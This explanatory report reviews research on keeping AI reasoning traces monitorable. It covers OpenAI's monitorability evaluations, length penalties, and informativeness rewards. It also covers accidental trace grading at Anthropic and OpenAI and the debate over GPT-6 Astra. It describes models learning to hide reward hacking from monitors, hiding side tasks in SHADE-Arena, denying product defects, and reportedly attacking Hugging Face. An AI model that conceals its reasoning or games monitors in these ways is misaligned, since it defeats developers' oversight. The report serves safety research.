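*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* advises developers not to assume that output-only training keeps traces readable. It also recommends that companies look for spillover in their largest models, test the remedies there, and explain how they addressed spillover when they cite readable traces as evidence of safety. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, considers it very plausible that spillover affects traces more than the small amounts of accidental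 grading that developers have disclosed. If so, a ban on grading traces would leave much of the problem in place.

Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models through further training. But a developer has to notice the loss before trying to repair it, and can't detect it from an unchanged benchmark score.

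## Experiments on the cost of keeping reasoning readable

Developers need tests that measure monitorability to notice when they are losing it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a large set of these tests and used them to study what developers give up to keep traces readable. Developers who put no safety constraint on the trace may still face this tradeoff, because the cheapest or most capable model isn't always the easiest to monitor.

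### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, built on three designs:

- An intervention evaluation changes the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change affected the answer.
- A process evaluation uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
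- An outcome-property evaluation concerns something measurable about the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning.

As in the flawed-reward experiments, the basic score is the monitor's detection rate times the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because no one can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the adjusted score as

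$$\min\left(1,\, \frac{F}{R}\right)\sqrt{N_0\,N_1}.$$

Here $F$ is the share of hint-matching answers that the monitor flags, and $R$ is the smallest share of those answers that the hint must have caused. $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the shares of negative cases that the monitor does not flag, without and with the hint respectively.

Suppose a hint raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 50%. The hint then caused at least $R = 30/50 = 60\%$ of the matching answers. If the monitor flags 45% of them, its detection score is $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$. With $N_0 = 0.95$ and $N_1 = 0.90$, the final score is 0.69. The detection score is lenient because a monitor that flags the right number of matching answers gets the full score even if it flags the wrong ones.

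Chance can also distort the score. If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it look effective about half the time. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later release of the tests, therefore uses 60% of the samples to check that the hint has a clear effect and calculates the score from the rest. In an earlier OpenAI result, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) had seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run. With the new method, too few cases from that stage passed the check to give a reliable score.

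### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning traces was much more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Over two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

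To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then applied reinforcement learning to each on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with the same average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

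A small model at high reasoning effort could match the performance of a large model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the theory, since a larger model can do more reasoning internally, without writing it out.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two drawbacks, depending on what the developer keeps constant. To match the large model's capability, the small model has to write many more tokens, which takes more compute. If compute is kept equal instead, the small model is less capable than the large one would be if it also reasoned for longer. OpenAI describes the size of the trade qualitatively, as slightly reduced capability for far more monitorability.

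Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a model a tenth as large can write 10,000 tokens with about the same computation the large model uses for 1,000. If the smaller model needed 20,000 tokens to match the large model's accuracy, it would use about twice as much computation. The user might also have to wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

OpenAI trained each model only once, which makes the trend less certain. The medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

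Asking for more reasoning only when a response needs inspection takes less compute. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning traces along with the original ones. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly. The new traces helped the monitor more than the models' answers to the follow-up questions did.

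### How much of a trace a monitor needs

The computing cost comes mostly from the extra tokens, so it matters whether a monitor needs all of them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models to reason more briefly about competition mathematics, using three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed length before grading it.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The team tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
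- The group length penalty (GLP) rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

They measured faithfulness separately from monitorability, by testing how much a trace helps other models predict the answer to a similar question, such as one about a patient with slightly different test results. A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers and doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply this fact can still follow it.

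If the predictions are correct with probability $a_0$ without the trace and $a_1$ with it, the faithfulness score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides. For the original Olmo3-7B, the trace raised accuracy from 64.18% to 77.92%, which gives 38.4%. L1 training with a 512-token target shortened the traces by about 70%, and the score fell to 21.5%. Across all models and methods, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings.

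Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute 74% of Olmo's loss to its answers becoming less consistent, because no trace can help predict a random change of answer. When they repeated a question, the original model gave its most common answer 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% after this training. With the 1,000-token target, glucose still appeared in Olmo's traces as the main factor in predicting diabetes, but the model's answers no longer varied reliably with glucose.

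Monitorability declined less. On a test of sycophancy, where the prompt reveals what the user would like to hear, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. A single clause such as "Since Greg is left leaning" is enough to reveal the influence. Scores fell more on medical questions with a misleading hint. L1 with the 512-token target lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models (from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B), while most other settings lowered it by 0.1 or less.

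The next table compares the original models with GLP and with L1's shortest target. Lengths and accuracy are for MATH-500.

| Model and training | Average trace, tokens | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 5,497 | 89% | 32.7% |
| GLP | 893 | 90% | 23.0% |
| L1, 512-token target | 436 | 69% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 4,406 | 92% | 29.9% |
| GLP | 855 | 91% | 33.1% |
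| L1, 512-token target | 347 | 68% | 30.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, original | 5,050 | 92% | 38.4% |
| GLP | 1,467 | 90% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512-token target | 1,231 | 68% | 21.5% |

GLP removed 71% to 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. L1's shortest target lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 points and, on the medical questions, damaged monitorability more than any other setting. The accuracy loss alone makes that setting unattractive, so a developer would have little reason to accept the loss of monitorability. Shorter traces don't fully explain the accuracy loss, because Olmo's accuracy was 22 points lower with L1 than with GLP even though its traces were almost as long.

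Earlier evidence on length penalties is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and co-authors (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from a word-count penalty, although some models learned to get around the count by reasoning in Chinese. They also cite Kaufmann and co-authors (2026), who found that a length penalty reduced monitorability on toy tasks. None of these results covers long tasks in which a model acts on a computer, because the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues could afford to train could not reliably complete such tasks.

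### Rewarding traces for predicting the output

A developer could train the model to write more informative traces instead of longer ones. The obvious method is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges its behaviour correctly. MacDermott and co-authors tried this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace.

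In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a reward of +1 when the monitor was right and −1 when it was wrong. They found that this kept cheating rare and monitor accuracy high on coding and mathematics tasks. But calculating the reward requires knowing the correct verdict for every response, so it can't cover misconduct that no one has anticipated.

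Both Anwar papers therefore reward something more general, which is how much the trace reveals about the output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $c_i$ and its output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. In words, a trace earns a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do.

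If an output has a probability of 0.8 after the trace that led to it and 0.2 after a second trace, the average is 0.5. The first trace then scores $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ before division by length, or 0.047 per token for a ten-token output. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after both traces, the score would be zero, so a vague trace that would fit any output scores zero even if the output is correct.

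The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output given the prompt, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward requires no monitor or labels, and it adds little computation because group relative policy optimisation already samples several responses to each prompt.

However, an informative trace may not contain the information that a monitor needs. If $O$ is the output, $C$ the trace, $X$ the prompt and $Y$ the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats, then

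$$I(O; C \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + I(O; C \mid X, Y).$$

Training raises the total on the left, but a monitor benefits only from the first term on the right. For example, a trace could reveal the names of a program's variables but nothing about whether the program cheats. The first term also limits how much the trace can help, since the trace can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y; C \mid X)}$. If $I(Y; C \mid X)$ is 0.005 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the limit is ten percentage points.

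### Training against a monitor without losing it

If rewarding informative traces prevents concealment, developers might be able to train against a monitor, which would challenge the usual advice to keep such pressure off the trace. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong direct pressure.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on three tasks with known flaws in the scoring. A coding task scored programs on two visible tests and held back a third. A mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the reward depended only on whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement unrelated to the original could earn the full reward.

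Training on the flawed task reward alone made the mathematics and Lean traces less revealing, and adding a reward for passing the monitor made this worse. On the coding task, the monitor reward reduced cheating for about 400 steps. The model then learned to cheat without revealing it in the trace, and cheating rose again.

With the informativeness reward, cheating instead faded during training on the coding task and never became established on the mathematics task. The Lean task was harder. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-12B, in percent, averaged over the first and last 20 batches of training.

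| Reward | Monitor accuracy | Reward hacking | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 73.5 → 17.1 | 5.6 → 83.2 | 16.5 → 10.4 |
| Task and monitor | 68.0 → 1.9 | 5.6 → 97.6 | 16.5 → 0.6 |
| Task, monitor and informativeness | 65.2 → 51.4 | 4.8 → 18.4 | 10.1 → 15.2 |

The third model did more honest work than the other two, and its traces were far easier to judge, but a monitor accuracy of 51.4% is still poor. Missed hacks can account for at most 18.4 points of the 48.6% error rate, so the monitor must have raised false alarms on at least 30% of all responses. Investigating each one would take a developer a lot of work.

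A readable trace that looks complete can also mislead. A judge model scored the mathematics traces from 0 to 4 on coverage, meaning how fully they explain the answer. Adding the monitor reward raised the average score from 2.13 to 3.27, but the monitor became worse at detecting cheating, so a high coverage score is weak evidence that a trace is honest. The informativeness reward raised the average only slightly further, to 3.33.

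The effect on capability depended on the model and tuning. When Anwar and colleagues trained small models on a correct task reward without a monitor, adding the informativeness reward could lower both the rate of correct answers and the monitor's accuracy. Careful tuning removed most of the loss. When the informativeness reward was too strong, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple traces and sometimes failed to produce usable code. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved fewer mathematics problems with the added reward than with the correct reward alone.

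On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.6% after training with the informativeness reward and 91.4% after training with the task reward. With a prompt that explained how the grading worked, the scores were 90.0% and 89.8%, respectively. The 9.8-point gap under the ordinary prompt could be a real loss or variation between runs, and telling which would require repeated runs.

A more basic weakness is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures whether the trace is informative to the model rather than to a person. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations, in an artificial setup that rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for the monitor's mistakes. Without the informativeness reward, the model left steps out of its traces and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, as expected if it needed those steps. With the reward, one of five runs stopped misleading the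 monitor and three still partly misled it. In the fifth, the traces became highly informative to the model but unreadable to the monitor, and accuracy collapsed.

These results show that training against a monitor doesn't always lead to concealment, but they don't yet justify training a leading model this way. The protection worked best where the model was able to solve the task honestly, and the researchers knew which flaw to look for when they tuned the reward.

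### Repairing a trace that has become less readable

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same reward for a safer purpose, in a separate stage of training without a monitor. Anwar and colleagues made two changes. They give no extra reward to traces already in the top quarter, which concentrates training on the least informative traces. They also limit how far the outputs that follow a given trace may differ from the original model's, which discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings.

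The limit is a budget $\epsilon$ on the chi-squared divergence, $\sum (p - q)^2 / q$, where $q$ is an output's original probability after a given trace and $p$ is its new probability. For example, if there are two equally likely outputs and the probability of one rises to 80%, the divergence is $0.3^2/0.5 + 0.3^2/0.5 = 0.36$, which is just within a budget of 0.4.

The team first tested the method on a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to conceal cheating on the coding task. In the next table, a true pass is a program that passes all the tests, and a hack is one that passes only the visible tests. The remaining programs fail even the visible tests. All figures are percentages.

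| Model | True passes | Hacks | Other failures | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to conceal | 11.2 | 86.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Informativeness reward, no limit | 20.7 | 10.7 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Informativeness reward with limit | 48.6 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all responses to about 17%. Without the limit, the reward damaged the model so much that more than two-thirds of the programs failed. Even with the limit, the share of programs that passed the visible tests fell from 97.5% to 75.2%, although genuine solutions more than quadrupled.

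To find out where the gain came from, the researchers had the original concealing model write code from the repaired model's reasoning traces. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model. The repaired model had therefore mostly learned to write different, more honest reasoning, and its way of turning reasoning into code had hardly changed. The remaining hacks also became easier to detect.

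The repair was incomplete and sensitive to the budget. The earlier Anwar paper reports that an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B solves 69.4% of the benchmark's training problems, so 48.6% on held-out problems probably means some ability was not recovered. Budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 gave true-pass rates of only 30% to 39%. The researchers chose the budget of 0.4 before seeing the held-out results, which makes it less likely that they picked a lucky run.

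In a second test, the team trained gpt-oss-120b for 200 steps to write shorter traces, then applied the repair. They measured monitorability as the geometric mean of a judge's scores for coverage and legibility, each from 0 to 4. Compression lowered monitorability from 3.794 to 3.480 on GPQA-Diamond. With a budget of 1, the repair recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, keeping 82.2% of the savings, and 23.6% on AIME, keeping 72.5%.

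These figures are fractions of a small loss, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The judge's scores may also fail to reflect misleading traces, as happened on the mathematics task. Another comparison in the paper gives the repaired model 3.465 on GPQA, below the 3.480 reported for the compressed model it started from. The two comparisons presumably used different judging conditions, but the discrepancy makes the exact recovery figure less certain.

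Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows. The repaired models use a budget of 1.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.38 | 78.62 | 77.92 |
| Original, with informativeness training | 49.62 | 79.00 | 80.83 |
| Compressed | 44.32 | 75.50 | 58.75 |
| Compressed, then repaired | 46.59 | 76.74 | 64.17 |

Compression caused the largest loss, 19 points on AIME. The repair seems to have recovered some of that loss, though a score on 60 problems with four answers each has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, the repair recovered 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost.

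Anwar and colleagues also repaired a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects after training on documents about concealment and monitoring. Its denial rate fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that a monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In all these tests, the researchers induced the problem themselves. It is unknown whether the method would repair concealment that arises by accident in a stronger model, or whether the gains would survive further training.

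Informativeness training left accuracy about the same or slightly higher for the original gpt-oss-120b, which needed no repair, but it lengthened the model's GPQA traces from an average of 71 sentences to 115. The monitorability tax in this case was the extra compute needed to generate longer traces.

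## Observations of released models

Anwar and colleagues damaged the traces themselves before repairing them, so they knew the cause. The developer of a released model has to infer the cause of any damage from the finished model. Evidence from released models is therefore less controlled, but it comes from training runs far larger than those in almost any published experiment. In some of these runs, graders could read traces that the developer had meant to hide from them.

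### The traces Anthropic exposed by mistake

Anthropic disclosed one such accident in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company tries to keep traces out of the reward, but a technical error let the reward code read them in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

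Access to a trace doesn't necessarily change the reward. A program that compares a number with the known answer may not use the trace even if it receives it. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response looks, and those scores could easily depend on what the trace contains.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible, either on how much the model can work out without legible reasoning or on how well it can keep a secret. In one test, replacing the trace with a paraphrase didn't reduce the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, so the model doesn't seem to rely on hidden meanings in its wording, at least in mathematics. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a side task without revealing it. On attempts with long traces, the success rate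 rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change in the model's control over its trace.

It's hard to attribute that change to the accident, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same error in their training. Comparing these models therefore can't separate the effects of exposure from those of capability.

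According to the risk report, Mythos Preview learned early in its training to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned in the same way from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their traces. A safety constraint on the trace may therefore keep affecting later models after the developer has dropped it.

### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

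Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the accident was part of a pattern, and listed two other cases. An earlier error had exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning traces to grading, in fewer than 0.01% of samples and mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether preventing this was a priority.

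Redwood accepts that the immediate harm is limited, because it doesn't consider these models very dangerous and Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable traces. Redwood's main complaint is about process, since a company that can't reliably carry out its own training plan may also get other safety measurements wrong, at a time when mistakes would matter more.

The most recent error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that none of the 100 examples does is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier Opus 4.6 error, so rare exposures need an automated test. Such a test could change only the trace in a stored response and check whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable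 process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Preventing accidents of this kind therefore takes little work and doesn't make the model any less capable.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the accidents had much effect on how Claude models write. He believes that their traces contain considerably less of their reasoning than the traces of OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but mainly for two other reasons. First, Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output, and sometimes think in the output, so rewards for good-looking outputs would also shape the trace. This is feedback spillover. Second, the examples Anthropic uses to start off a model's reasoning may include cases where a model clearly reasoned without writing it down. A new model could learn that habit and apply it widely.

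Greenblatt's view is plausible because both mechanisms could act on far more than 8% of training, but it is still a guess based on how the models behave. Only Anthropic could test it, by training a Claude model with different starting examples or a sharper separation between trace and output. Greenblatt expects the effect to be mostly on propensity, meaning that the models write less when they don't need to, rather than on their ability to do difficult reasoning that leaves no sign in the trace.

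### OpenAI's disclosure

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect when training scores a trace, and found language-model graders that had access to the traces of the models they were scoring. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task).

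OpenAI looked for harm in three ways and concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It checked whether graders gave different rewards when they could see the trace, and found no easily measurable difference. It also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and again found the score unaffected. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately scored traces. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the trace properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

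OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft before publication and answered all of Redwood's most important questions in the final version. Redwood mostly agrees with the analysis and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have added about deploying these models.

The remaining 20% comes mostly from the limits of the measurements. OpenAI found that graders with and without the trace agreed about as often as two graders without it whose prompts differed slightly. If those two graders disagree on, say, 3% of responses, the test could easily miss a case where seeing the trace changes 1% of scores. That sounds negligible, but the training runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens, so the trace could have changed the scores for as many as

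$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The longest terminal run in the spillover experiments covered 40,000 attempts. Unless those attempts averaged more than 37,500 tokens, the run used fewer tokens than this. The comparison is rough, because the penalty in that run targeted a behaviour that came up in nearly every attempt, but it shows that 1.5% of a company's training isn't necessarily a small amount.

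Redwood also worries that rare content could disappear without affecting the monitorability score. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time. This would happen in only 15 of every million trajectories. (Redwood's review gives ten times this number, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and tests for hints or cheating would show no change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they consider this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

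Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. Even then, it thinks the trace would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which developers could have used to improve later models.

Redwood notes that a rule against scoring traces would stop neither feedback spillover nor the unrevealing habits a new model can pick up by learning from an older model's outputs. Greenblatt's view of Anthropic is similar. In both cases, Redwood suspects that ordinary training shapes traces more than the accidents did.

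### What the accidents reveal about capability

Neither company appears to have reported a difference in capability that it attributes to the exposure. OpenAI measured rewards and monitorability, and Anthropic discusses the effect only in terms of concealed reasoning. The exposure may still have affected capability. The graders weren't meant to impose a particular safety constraint, so they could have pushed the traces in any direction. They may have rewarded confident reasoning in one task and brief reasoning in another, or given the trace no weight.

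The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to a controlled experiment. If OpenAI kept everything else the same and only hid the trace from the grader, it has two versions of a leading model that differ only in whether training scored the trace. Testing both on competition mathematics and coding would come closest yet to the comparison missing from the reinforcement learning studies. The measured difference would probably be small, with a large margin of error, because so little of the training was affected, but it would put an upper limit on the capability loss from light, unplanned pressure on the trace.

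Because its error was limited to three kinds of task, Anthropic could also check whether Mythos Preview's traces are less revealing on those tasks than on others, such as software engineering. A null result would be hard to interpret, since the tasks differ in other ways and the effect might have spread to all of them. A clear difference would be informative, particularly if models without the error didn't show it.

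The accidental exposures are weak evidence for or against a deliberate constraint. OpenAI could find no large effect from them, which makes it less likely that briefly exposing the trace to a grader always destroys the trace's value. But developers can't infer from them what would happen if a grader scored every trace against a safety policy, as in SAVeR², because the pressure would be much stronger and more consistent.

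### The dispute over Astra

Traces can also become less informative without any penalty if the model needs to write less. This was the subject of a public dispute in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that part of the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that a looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. If a model has $L$ layers and runs a block of $k$ of them $r$ times, each token passes through

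$$L + (r-1)k$$

layers of computation. For example, a 60-layer model that runs a block of 20 layers three times has an effective depth of 100 layers, but stores the parameters of only 60. The two extra rounds leave no text for a monitor to read.

Looped transformers are attractive because they are efficient. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for a leading model, a developer that rejected the design to keep reasoning readable would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance, which would be a very large monitorability tax. The savings could be quite different at Astra's scale and with its limited use of loops.

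Critics objected to the precedent as well as to the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, and that investigators relied on the models' traces to work out what had happened. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point and asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

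Some of the critics and defenders had previously been on the same side. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Kokotajlo was also a co-author. Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to Constantin, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

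Pachocki replied that the reporting had caused undue alarm. He said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes".

His argument about what looping does to Astra is strong. Doubling the depth gives a model twice as many layers of silent computation per token, while a trace of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 passes in sequence. A task that needs thousands of dependent steps would therefore still need a trace. The critics' concern about precedent is also reasonable, because nothing in the design limits $r$. A developer could increase the number of loops in each new model, and each increase would look small compared with the last model. Kokotajlo's proposed technical standard would address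 this better than an argument about whether Astra has crossed a line, because it could set a maximum depth.

### OpenAI's own results on Astra

Astra's lower monitorability is less disputed than its architecture. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the technical document released with the model, as calling the decrease "substantial". The decrease also affects monitors that see the full context, at most output lengths.

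Models' control over their reasoning traces has increased quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI told 13 reasoning models how to write their traces and measured how often they complied. The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, and models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. OpenAI considered the low scores good news, since a model that can't follow instructions about its trace may also be unable to conceal its reasoning. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra's system card reports compliance rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

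OpenAI defends releasing Astra anyway by arguing that alignment is the main protection and monitoring is only a second layer. It reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide complicated reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

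The drop in flags is hard to interpret if they came from a monitor that reads traces, because the flag rate then depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of cases, giving a flag rate of 0.8%. A rate of 0.4% for Astra could mean that misbehaviour had halved and detection was unchanged, or that misbehaviour was unchanged and detection had fallen to 40%. The second possibility is extreme, and a model's actions give a monitor plenty of evidence even without a trace. OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that Astra misbehaves less. Still, flag counts are less reliable evidence of good behaviour when a model is less readable, so a developer comparing two models should use tests that detect misbehaviour without the trace.

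Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave his reasons for expecting the decline to continue. He lists three developments that weaken OpenAI's approach of leaving the reasoning itself unsupervised:

1. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text is less clear.
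2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no trace.

Only the first of these concerns where a developer applies pressure, and the developer has little choice there because an assistant that sends emails has to learn to write acceptable ones. The other two would affect even a company that fully followed the rule against scoring traces.

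### How training changes the need to write

Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studies these causes using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without a trace, and the second is how well it can control its trace when told to. Under Korbak and colleagues' distinction, the first measures how much a model needs to write, and the second measures whether it could stop writing what it doesn't need.

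The need to write depends mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Its standard measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of a test text before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives them all 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability.

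Prediction could have this effect because much of the text on the internet gives results without the working behind them. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", a model has to compute 408 in a single forward pass or guess. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for doing as many such calculations silently as its layers allow. The limit from the theorems about circuit depth still applies, but He and colleagues found that models can be far below it, so better training could increase silent reasoning considerably without any change in depth.

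*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles results on perplexity and finds that it correlates strongly with what the later, fine-tuned models can do without a reasoning trace. In the post, draganover asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. A correlation across models can't fully separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of the size, data and computing power that lower it. This matters little for predicting monitorability, because developers will keep increasing all three to get better models.

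Astra seems to be much more capable without a reasoning trace than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this ability by the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide partly because Astra solves nearly everything in some existing tests, and the paper calls for tests with longer tasks. Even a time horizon of 8 minutes would cover a fair amount of ordinary technical work.

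OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its trace. It had earlier found that monitorability changed little over most of two large reinforcement learning runs. These findings are compatible because they rely on different measures, and a model can become better at controlling its trace when instructed while still writing openly when no one asks it not to. OpenAI accepts that both measures are imperfect for this reason, but concludes that together they indicate traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

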